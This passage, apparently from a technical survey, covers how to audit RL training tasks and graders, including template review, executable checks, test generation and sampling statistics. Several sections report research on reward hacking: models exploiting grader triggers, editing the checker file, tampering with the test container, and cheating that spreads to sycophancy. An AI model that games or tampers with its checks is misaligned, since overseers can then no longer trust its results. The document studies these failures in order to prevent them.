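The harm also depends on how reliably the defect produces a false pass. When writing "python" produced one only 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the loophole. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole had no effect on it.

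These triggers are artificial and the task is simple, though a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. Studies of graders with naturally occurring flaws have found mixed results. According to Gupta and Joshi, the language model used as the grader in one study tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Another study trained a model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with weak tests, and found little harm. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy hardly changed and the share of answers wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps.

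A likely explanation is that the gaps in the MBPP tests differed from problem to problem, so the policy found no single trick that worked on many of them, whereas the opening phrase worked everywhere. By this reasoning, a thousand tests that each require a different unstated function name would act much like noise, but a thousand machine-written graders that only search the source files for expected snippets would all reward the same trick. Chen and colleagues found one such grader for a Scala bug.

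Sound tasks elsewhere in the training set offer some protection. When Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed grader with a perfect one, using the perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs. The "python" runs needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Habits that carry over to other tasks

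Several experiments suggest that a policy rewarded for a shortcut on one task also takes shortcuts on others, though how far this spreads varies. A few bad tasks may therefore do more harm than they would if each shortcut affected only the task that rewarded it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding environments that it could cheat. They then tested it on new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on a similar set built from SWE-bench and on short writing tasks with an obvious scoring loophole. They had also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. Those versions learned to cheat on the coding problems too.

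*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to cheat without being shown examples of cheating. In its environment, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that checks the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six improved at the puzzle, even though they could have edited the file at any time.

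They then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before the reinforcement learning began. All the solutions had passed the tests, but 1.2% had done so by cheating. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went on to cheat in 80 to 90% of rollouts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. The learned cheating also carried over to standard programming problems. Developers often train new models on solutions that a grader has accepted, so shortcuts that a weak grader accepts can spread to models that never attempted the original task.

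Shortcuts may also spread between different kinds of work. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that when a model learned to game coding rewards, its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy in turn raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The researchers had set this model up specifically to exploit rewards, so the figures may overstate what an ordinary run would produce. They note that the result agrees with 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reward hacking generalises beyond the setting where a model learns it.

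*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tries to predict which habits will spread during training. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. In experiments on small models, traits associated with high reward became more common, even when the reward did not depend on them. A trait that no rollout showed at the start could not spread. If a task's weak tests reward a shortcut, other habits that tend to appear in rollouts using it, such as not checking the result, could therefore spread too.

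*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model tries to work out what the grader will reward and provides that. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar hypothesis. If the prediction is right, adding more kinds of tasks will not necessarily dilute a loophole's effect and may favour models that look for loopholes in general.

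Evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seeking is still limited. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that, as its reinforcement learning progressed, a model sided more with what it believed its grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

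### Why the average defect rate is not enough

Auriel W's rule of thumb is to fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5% of episodes to fail. This limit is sensible for crashes and timeouts, which resemble random noise, but much less useful for defects in graders.

Suppose two sets of 32,000 tasks each contain 1,600 defective ones, or 5%. In the first set, each defective task's tests demand a different unstated detail. The policy loses credit for good work on those tasks and learns little else from them. In the second set, all 1,600 defective tasks came from one template, and their grader accepts any attempt that edits a particular file. At a hundred rollouts per task, the policy has 160,000 chances to find the trick, and each success makes the next more likely. The second set could do far more harm, but the two would look equal in a report that gave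 only the defect rate.

A reviewer who finds a defect needs to record whether the grader rejects good work or accepts bad work, and what an attempt must do to benefit from it, then find out how many other tasks share the same cause. A low-coverage test written by hand for a single bug may be safe to leave in, but the same fault in a template or in a pipeline's test-writing prompt is urgent, even if a reviewer has seen it only once.

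## Reviewing the generator and running each task's checks

If 1,600 defective tasks come from one template, the easiest way to find them is to read the template. The same is true of a prompt that a language model follows to write tasks or tests. Reviewers can read the template or prompt closely once, then use automatic checks to run each task.

Requirements inspection works fairly well here because there are few documents and a colleague usually wrote them. But reviewers have to look for loopholes as well as honest misunderstandings.

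### The prompts behind 10,000 synthetic tasks

Wang and colleagues call their pipeline for inventing applications Agent World Model. A language model does the writing at every stage:

1. It expands a list of 100 popular websites into 1,000 applications. Filters remove near-duplicates and sites whose value lies in their content, such as news.
2. It writes ten tasks for each application.
3. It works out which database tables those tasks need and fills them with sample records.
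4. It designs a set of tools, then writes the application's code. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after a rollout. A model acting as judge reads the result along with the rollout and decides the reward.

The pipeline runs the databases and applications as it builds them. If something crashes, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times.

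The prompts fill only about a dozen pages, so people can read them, unlike the two million lines of application code. The task-writing prompt is one page long. It requires tasks to contain all the necessary information, yet one of its examples is a request for the five most popular restaurants in San Francisco. "Most popular" could mean highest rated or most reviewed, and a model that imitates the example could write similarly ambiguous tasks for many applications. Another example requires a "concise 3-paragraph summary highlighting business impact", which a database comparison cannot grade.

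A reviewer would also question the pipeline's tolerances. The pipeline accepts a database if fewer than 10% of the tables fail to build, and if every attempt misses that threshold, it keeps the best one. Any task that needs a missing table is then impossible.

The reward rules apply to every task too. A badly formed or invented tool call ends the rollout with a reward of −1, and the policy has to use tools even when it should decline. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 before training to 70.8 after. Wang and colleagues think this requirement probably caused the drop, although their 14-billion-parameter model didn't show one.

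Reading the prompts will not reveal every mistake the model makes when it follows them. Two language models examined 100 of the finished applications. One reported bugs in 74% of them and judged that the bugs blocked 14% of the tasks, while the other reported bugs in 83% and judged that they blocked 11.5%. A manual inspection found that 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code did not handle, and 14% from operations that broke the database's rules. Adding instructions about both to the coding prompt might prevent many of these bugs.

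### The programs behind templated tasks

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) converts programming-contest problems into reasoning tasks. The policy gets a problem and a specific input, and must work out the answer itself instead of writing a program.

A language model first reads each contest problem and notes what determines its size, such as the length of a list. The pipeline keeps the problem only if every input has exactly one correct answer and that answer is a number, an array or a string. The model then writes a short program that generates random inputs of any requested size.

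This program must pass two checks. The breadth check generates inputs of many sizes and requires several independent, known-correct solutions to agree on the answers. The depth check generates many inputs of one size and requires the answers to vary, so that the policy cannot earn reward by always giving the same one. The pipeline then finds the largest input that fits in the prompt and that the solutions can handle in time, and divides the range of sizes up to that limit into difficulty levels. Xu and colleagues started with 4,973 suitable problems and produced 2,739 environments, each able to generate unlimited tasks.

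They point out that an environment with endless tasks "still shares a limited set of templates and failure modes", and they worry that a policy stops learning once it has mastered those patterns. Because the patterns are shared, a reviewer can cover every task the environment will ever produce in one reading. Defects also cluster for the same reason, which affects how to draw and interpret a sample.

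One published example has a fault that a person who understood the problem could spot in a minute by reading the generator. The problem gives a list of numbers and allows the solver to reverse the signs of a run at the start and a run at the end, to make the total as large as possible. The generator, as printed, draws only positive numbers, so the best choice is always to change nothing, and the task becomes simple addition. The task would still pass the breadth check, because all the correct solutions would return the same sum, and the depth check, because the sums vary.

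The same program draws numbers from 1 to 99 without repeats, so it would crash at the top five difficulty levels, which need between 112 and 318 numbers. The printed code may be a simplified version of what ran. In another example, the answer is always the length of the list, which the depth check should have caught.

Reading all 2,739 generators at ten minutes each would take about 460 hours. Reviewing the prompt used to write them is a better first step. It includes an instruction to use values in a "reasonable range" but none to cover the full range that the problem allows. Adding one sentence with that instruction could improve every generator.

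Reviewers can also test a generator with a deliberately simple solver. A program that only added up the numbers would get full marks on *SCALER*'s sign-reversing task. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more serious case, in an environment where the policy must diagnose faulty computer-training jobs generated from 30 patterns. In an early version, extra data in the prompt leaked the answers, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. After the developers fixed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296.

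### One ambiguous sentence in 1,000 tasks

Suppose a template reads "List all orders over {amount} since {date}", and the generator fills it in 1,000 times with different amounts, dates and databases. The grader counts orders placed on the date itself, but a reasonable reader might leave them out.

The difference matters only if a large enough order falls on that exact date, which happens in, say, 300 of the tasks. Someone checking one of the other 700 would get the expected answer under either reading and might never notice the ambiguity. In the 300 affected tasks, a policy that leaves the date out half the time loses the reward for half of its otherwise correct answers. It would probably learn to include the date, since models can adapt when a check consistently rejects correct answers, but its users might not read dates that way.

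A reviewer who spots the word "since" in the template can write two short solvers, one that includes the date and one that excludes it, and run both on every task. The graders accept the first solver on all 1,000 tasks and the second on 700, so the reviewer learns that the ambiguity affects 300 tasks without reading any of the tasks. Changing the template to "on or after {date}" corrects every task statement, and the graders can stay as they are. This might take an hour or two. Labelling all 1,000 tasks individually would take 1,050 hours at the 1.05 hours per task that Oliva and colleagues needed.

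A careless repair affects just as many tasks. If the reviewer wrote "after {date}" instead, the 300 ambiguous statements would contradict their graders. Running the two solvers again would expose the mistake, because the one that follows the new wording would fail all 300 tasks.

Fixing a prompt is less predictable than fixing a template, because the language model has to write the tasks again and the new versions can have new faults. Every automatic check therefore has to run again.

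### Checks that run on every task

Mined tasks have no common template because each statement comes from a different bug report. Reviewers can still read the pipeline's filters and any prompts that rewrite statements or create tests, but they depend more on running the tasks.

The most basic check is that the grader accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty answer. For a mined coding task, the tests must fail on the original code and pass after the developers' fix. If the reference solution fails, the environment, the grader or the solution is broken. If an empty answer passes, the policy can earn reward for doing nothing.

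*SWE-Factory* (2025) measured how reliably a program can make this fail-to-pass check. Three language models built test environments for an overlapping set of bug reports, and 1,030 of the environments were usable. The program used only the exit code, a number that a test run returns to show whether it succeeded. People then read the test reports and confirmed 718 of the 778 environments that the program had classed as going from fail to pass, a precision of 92%. The program missed no genuine cases, so its recall was 100%.

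In all 60 disputed cases, the tests crashed on the original code before any could run. In one case, from the Python library attrs, the tests import a function named `to_bool` that exists only after the developers' fix. The pylint task has the same fault. A stricter program could flag such tasks by requiring the tests to start running on the original code. Even without these cases, the 92% would not be the share of sound tasks, because the tests can still go from failing to passing when the bug report is vague and the tests are weak.

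*K2-Horizon* (2026) also warns that if the reference solution and the grader derive the answer in the same way, they can share an error that lets the reference pass while the grader rejects every correct answer. It therefore calls for an independent check that puts the expected answer back into the original problem. *SCALER* uses several independent solutions, which offers similar protection.

Repeated runs should give the same result. For its terminal tasks, Reflection required the reference solution to score 1.0 on five attempts and a script that did nothing to score 0.0 on five, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Five runs reliably catch only severe instability. A correct solution that fails at random 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of passing all five, and one that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance.

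A task that works on its developer's machine may break in the training system, which has its own limits on memory, time and network access. Reflection therefore reran its coding tasks through the path used in training. The system extracted the submitted patch, applied it in a separate environment and graded it there. Trial batches of terminal tasks revealed sandboxes that were too small and graders that ran out of time. In programming-contest problems, some time limits suited C++ but were too short for Python, so Reflection tested Python solutions and allowed Python on only 70% of the contest problems.

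The last of these checks is for leaked solutions. A copy of a code repository may contain later commits that include the fix, so Reflection removed those commits. It also made tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the policy to rebuild it. In these tasks, Reflection scanned for leftover copies of the deleted code and had other agents try to recover them.

Grading in a separate environment also stops the policy from tampering with the tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in a container that the submitted patch could change. Running the reference solution and an empty answer would not have revealed this flaw, since the first would have passed and the second would have failed, as they should.

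### What a working task can still get wrong

The water-tank task from earlier could pass all these checks even though its statement is ambiguous and its test is weak. A careful program turns the pumps off, the original code leaves them on, and every run gives the same result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that a task can execute correctly and still be underspecified, which is why Reflection also had language models review the statements and tests.

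In another setting, *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measured how much such checks can miss. People examined 80 unrepaired synthetic websites and labelled 1,286 defects, about 16 per site. Simple rule-based checks rarely raised false alarms but missed many defects in meaning and consistency, and many that made tasks impossible.

Weak graders seem to be especially common. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), a language model audited three collections of terminal tasks. Even in the cleanest, it judged only 35.8% of the environments free of defects and flagged 40.4% for having too weak a grader. Some graders checked only the format of the output, and others relied on a value the agent reported. Such graders pass a correct reference solution and fail an empty answer, so testing them with those two inputs doesn't reveal the weakness.

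More convincing wrong answers test a grader better. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried graders on a reference patch with one of its added lines removed, and on a reference script that stopped partway through. They also removed individual checks from a grader to see whether the grade of any trial answer would change. If no grade changes, the trial answers don't test the removed check.

### Generating tests to expose weak graders

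*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. The model finds a suitable place in the project's existing tests and adds the new ones there. UTBoost then runs the new tests on the reference patch and on coding agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If an agent's patch behaves differently from the reference patch, people decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

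In one task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test left out values from both the x and y columns. One agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only x had missing values.

UTBoost found weak tests in 7.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Separately, it found that the benchmark's software misread some test names in the output, causing errors in the lists of required tests for 54.2% of Verified tasks. Exit codes avoid this problem, and in *SWE-Factory* they matched a human reading of all 2,085 test reports.

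Later methods found many more weak tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran each project's full test suite, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the fix. This step alone produced the figure of 7.8% incorrect patches cited earlier. They then had a model write tests to expose differences in behavior between a passing patch and the reference patch, and found a difference for 29.6% of the patches.

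Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of these patches and were certain that 28.6% were incorrect. One was meant to stop SymPy from wrongly rejecting coordinates as imaginary in a particular mode, but it switched off the check in that mode, so coordinates that were actually imaginary got through as well.

The system in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for code that is related to the fix but that the tests never run, and writes tests for it. A model then invents plausible wrong patches that pass the original tests, and the system writes more tests to reject them, so it does not rely only on mistakes that agents have already made.

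| Method and task set | Tasks with weak tests | Passing patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, Lite | 23 of 300 | 28.4% of those on the 23 tasks |
| UTBoost, Verified | 26 of 500 | 15.7% of those on the 26 tasks |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, Verified | Not counted | About 11%, by extrapolation |
| SWE-ABS, Verified | 251 of 500 | 19.8% |

The *SWE-ABS* paper reports that UTBoost strengthened only 10 Verified tasks, while UTBoost's own paper reports 26. The gap between the two methods is large with either figure, so a low count of weak tests may only mean that the search was not very thorough.

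Stronger tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on details of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation. The team's showcase example is also debatable. The bug report asked Django's developers to pass a database password in a different way, and the new test rejects 25 patches that fail when the password is a number instead of text. An experienced engineer might foresee a numeric password, but the bug report, as the paper summarises it, does not mention one.

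For training, some extra strictness may be acceptable if it closes a loophole, since consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage than consistently rejecting right ones in experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Generating tests with UTBoost cost about $1.60 per task. At that rate, 32,000 mined tasks would cost roughly $51,000, compared with $3.2 million for manual labelling, though people would still have to review the disagreements. Training also produces plenty of rollouts for trying out the new tests.

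### What project maintainers reject

Project maintainers also apply a higher standard than passing tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their own decisions. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the models could not respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

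Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, which better tests could catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejection rate overstates how often the tests accepted faulty code. Rewarding a policy only for passing tests does not discourage verbose or unconventional code. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent graders either. When they reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%.

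## Sampling audits

Executable checks can expose a broken environment or a weak grader, but some defects show up only when someone reads the task. Most groups cannot read 32,000 tasks, but two people could read 300 in a month, or about 315 hours of work at the pace Oliva and colleagues recorded. If reviewers draw the 300 at random, they can also use what they find to estimate how common defects are in the tasks they did not read.

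### Acceptance sampling

For about a century, factories have judged goods by inspecting samples. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes how to decide whether to accept a batch, or lot, of a product. The inspector draws a random sample of n items and accepts the lot if at most c are defective.

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, consider a 1,000-item lot. The buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defective items. Inspecting 75 items and allowing no defects achieves this, and so does inspecting 170 and allowing two. If the factory's output is normally 0.45% defective, 29% of ordinary lots fail with the smaller sample and only 4% with the larger one. Inspectors must check every item in a failed lot, so using the larger sample reduces the average number of items inspected per lot from 340 to 205.

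The number of defects in the sample determines what happens to the lot. Dodge and Romig say they do not use that number to estimate the lot's quality, and they assume that inspectors never overlook a defect.

In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied acceptance sampling to labelled datasets. They found that it could require up to 50% fewer items to be read than estimating the error rate, while giving similar guarantees.

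Suppose a lab wants to accept at least 95% of task sets that are 1% defective and at most 5% of those that are 5% defective. The smallest sample that meets both targets is 181 tasks, with the lab accepting the set if no more than four are defective. The table shows how often sets with different defect rates would pass. The last column assumes that reviewers notice only a quarter of the defects, as readers using the best technique did in the ambiguity experiments by Kamsties and colleagues.

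| True defect rate | Accepted if reviewers catch everything | Accepted if they catch a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 37% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 53% |

With the weaker reviewers, a set with 3,200 bad tasks out of 32,000 would pass more often than not.

The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is meant for a series of lots from one supplier. Buyers inspect less when a supplier's quality stays high and more when it drops. ISO says the purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer, which would suit a lab that buys tasks from the same vendor every month. A second part, published in 2020, covers isolated lots and is closer to the situation of a group building one training set.

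Tom Gilb, a systems engineer, applied sampling to requirements documents. In Modern Analyst's *Using Extreme Inspections to Significantly Improve Requirements Practice*, Rolf Götz describes how he used Gilb's method on a project with almost 100 use cases. Inspectors read one to three pages very slowly, count violations of fixed rules and estimate the number of defects per page. If the estimate is above a limit, the writers revise the document and the inspectors sample it again. Götz's 25 inspections covered about 3% of the pages, and the average fell from about 24 defects per page to 8.

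Small samples were effective in that project because defects were so common that a page or two was enough for a verdict, and because the team applied what it learned to the pages that nobody had inspected. A task set in which a few percent of tasks are bad needs a much larger sample. Inspection also doesn't improve a pipeline until someone changes its code or prompts.

### What a clean sample shows

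Suppose reviewers read 300 random tasks and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the whole set is defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound tasks is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For a sample of n tasks:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For a sample of 300 tasks the bound is about 1%, so a set of 32,000 could still contain up to about 320 bad tasks. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for side effects that no patient experienced in a small medical trial.

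In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used this reasoning to check a language model that judged mathematics answers. They found no mistakes in 100 random judgements and concluded that the error rate was at most 3%. Whenever they found errors in a sample, they revised the judge's prompt and drew a new sample. Reusing the old sample would have made the judge look more accurate than it was, because they had just fixed the errors in it.

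The bound covers only defects that reviewers can see. If they catch a share s of the defects, a clean sample of n tasks shows that s × p is below 3/n, where p is the defect rate, so p is below 3/(s × n). Reviewers who catch a quarter of the defects can rule out only defect rates above about 4%, or about 1,270 bad tasks in 32,000. They would have to read 1,200 tasks to bring that limit back to 1%.

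An average catch rate can also hide the fact that reviewers miss almost every defect of a particular type. For example, faulty reference solutions were about as common in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had screened, as in the unscreened SWE-Gym. Finding no defects of such a type in a sample, however large, is almost no evidence that they are absent.

A sample can miss rare defects even if reviewers catch every defect they read. Suppose a set of 32,000 tasks contains 10 bad ones. If reviewers read a random fraction f of the set, each bad task has a 1 − f chance of being left out, and the chance that all ten are left out is about (1 − f)^10. This chance is 5% when f is 0.259, so reviewers would have to read about 8,300 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they read 300, the chance is 9%. If reviewers catch only a quarter of the defects they read, they have a 6%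 chance of missing all ten even when they read all 32,000 tasks.

Missing ten such tasks matters most if they share a loophole.

### Correcting for missed defects and false alarms

Real reviewers also flag sound tasks, as OpenAI's strict rule for SWE-bench probably did. Two numbers describe their mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of defective tasks that they flag, and specificity (Sp) is the share of sound tasks that they pass. If the true defect rate is π, the share of tasks they flag is

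q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. The formula's denominator is the same J used earlier to measure how much signal remains when a grader is noisy. If J is zero, reviewers flag good and bad tasks equally often, and the audit provides no information.

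The two language models that Aggarwal and Hu used on SWE-bench Verified flagged 23.4% of the tasks. On tasks of known status, the models had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 96%. With those values, the formula gives a corrected rate of 22.8%. But those estimates came mostly from clear cases. If the models flag 15% of sound tasks in the full benchmark, rather than 4%, the corrected rate is only 11%.

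The correction therefore depends on the error rates also holding for the tasks being audited. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also assumes that the sample used to measure the error rates is independent of the sample being corrected. A lab could measure its reviewers' error rates by mixing tasks of known status into their queue, much as OpenAI tested its annotators on 50 labelled tasks before hiring them.

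The correction needs many labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J². For reviewers with a J of 0.25, the variance is 16 times what it would be with a J of 1, so the interval is four times as wide.

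The interval should also account for the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that judges whether two comments on a scientific paper make similar points. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study redraws the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applies the formula each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

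### Tasks that share a template

Reading many tasks from the same template adds little if those tasks tend to be good or bad together. Reviewers will be tempted to do it because each additional task is quick to read once they understand the template.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the defect status of two tasks from the same template. At 0, knowing about one task tells a reviewer nothing about the next, and at 1, all the tasks from a template are sound or all are defective. Suppose reviewers read m tasks from a template, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

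(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be for m independent tasks. With 100 tasks per template and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.8, or about 80. If reviewers pick 30 templates and read 100 tasks from each, their 3,000 readings give about as much information as 37 independent ones. If they find no defects, the upper bound is around 8%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent tasks. Reading one task from each of 300 random templates would lower the bound to about 1% with a tenth of the work.

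A simple random sample from the whole set avoids the problem. Because every task is equally likely to be chosen, the formulas for clean samples hold for that set no matter how the defects are arranged.

Grouping can still be worthwhile when ρ is low and getting started takes a long time, as with mined tasks from unfamiliar repositories. Say a team has 350 hours, needs two hours to learn a repository and takes half an hour to read a task. It could read one task from each of 140 repositories, or ten tasks from each of 50. The 500 grouped readings are equivalent to 263 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only 61 if ρ is 0.8.

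A small pilot can estimate ρ. Reviewers read two tasks from each of, say, 50 templates and calculate

ρ ≈ 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

This is the formula for Krippendorff's alpha, with two tasks from one template in place of two annotators of one task. If 20 of the 100 tasks are defective, random pairs would differ 32% of the time. If only 4 of the 50 pairs differ, ρ is about 0.75.

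In a related measurement, one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found a high correlation, 0.53, between grader errors on eight rollouts of the same prompt, although the prompts' difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, eight rollouts carry about as much information on the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark of short video steps, reports that 95.8% of 756 audited samples were valid, with an interval of 94.1% to 97.0%, but notes that this interval ignores the dependence between samples from the same video.

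### Sampling by source and by use

Dodge and Romig advised inspectors not to combine batches made from different materials or by different methods. A training set that mixes mined, synthetic and templated tasks does this. If a random sample of 300 tasks contains no defects, and 30 of those tasks come from one small source, the upper bound on the defect rate is 1% for the whole set but nearly 10% for that source.

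Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each source. The overall defect rate is then the average of the sources' rates, weighted by each source's share of the set. Reviewers can also accept one source and reject another. *When and What to Ask* (2026) audited two kinds of generated dialogue tasks in this way, with 50 of each kind balanced across four source domains.

Sampling the same number of attempts from every domain can skew the overall result when some domains have more tasks than others. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates tasks for agents that operate desktop and scientific software. Its developers drew ten random attempts from each of 16 domains, and human experts agreed with the automatic grader on 82.5% of the 160. Agreement was 78% on the ten desktop domains, which implies 90% on the six scientific ones. The desktop domains supply 22,322 of the 27,851 tasks, or 80%, but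 made up only 62.5% of the sample. Weighting the two groups by their number of tasks lowers the agreement to about 80.4%.

For training, a task's weight should reflect how often the policy trains on it. The run in *AgentMercury* used only about 7% of its tasks, so defects in the rest could not affect it. The easiest way to apply these weights is to draw the sample from the training log instead of the task list. A task used ten times is then ten times as likely to be picked as a task used once.

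Even the log overstates the influence of some tasks, because a group of rollouts with equal rewards gives the policy no learning signal. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, of which 142 (28%) had tests that rejected correct fixes. These 142 tasks supplied only 20% of the groups with unequal rewards, mainly because the starting model had never solved 57 of them, and those 57 produced less than 1% of such groups. A short trial run before the main training can provide similar weights for the audit.

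### Combining human and machine labels

People can label only a few hundred of the 32,000 tasks. A language model can label them all, but it makes systematic mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine the two sets of labels and still get a valid confidence interval. The method estimates the defect rate from the model's labels on the unread tasks, then corrects it by the average difference between human and model labels on the tasks that people read.

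Suppose the machine flags 21% of the unread tasks. People read 300 random tasks and find 60 defective, or 20%. Among those 300, the machine missed 7 defective tasks and wrongly flagged 10 sound ones, so it overstated the rate by 3/300, or one percentage point. The corrected estimate for the unread tasks is therefore 20%.

The human labels alone already gave an estimate of 20%, but with a margin of about 4.5 points either way. Combining them with the machine labels reduces the margin to about 2.7 points. The two sets of labels differ on only 17 tasks, so their average difference varies much less than the labels themselves. People working alone would have to read about 830 tasks to get the same margin.

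*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version, in which a number λ (lambda) controls how much the estimate relies on the machine:

estimate = λ × (average machine label on unread tasks) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on read tasks

The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased, but a poor machine can make the estimate less precise. If the machine in the example flagged 21% of tasks at random, the margin with λ = 1 would grow to about 6.5 points, which is worse than ignoring the machine. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, so a useless machine gets a weight close to zero.

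The method makes no assumptions about how the machine works, but it requires people to read a random sample of the same set, not tasks chosen because the machine flagged them. The machine must also not have learned from the labels used to correct it. Zrnic (2023) notes in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that the original method assumes a good model already exists, and offers a version for teams that have to train one with the same small set of labels.

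The human labels also have to be right, since the method uses them to correct the machine's results. When the machine finds a real defect that the reviewer overlooked, the calculation counts it as a false alarm. If reviewers miss most defects, the method gives a precise estimate of the rate they would have found by reading every task, which may be far below the true rate. If the defect is so rare that none of the 300 tasks has it, the human labels provide no information about how often the machine misses it.

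### Published audits of training sets

Several groups have published audits of randomly sampled tasks. The largest is by Zhu and Kang, who drew 600 tasks from the training portion of BIRD, a collection of questions for a model to translate into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until the corrections passed. They corrected errors in 372 of the 600 tasks. Five models trained on the original tasks scored 5 to 12% lower than the same models trained on the corrected versions.

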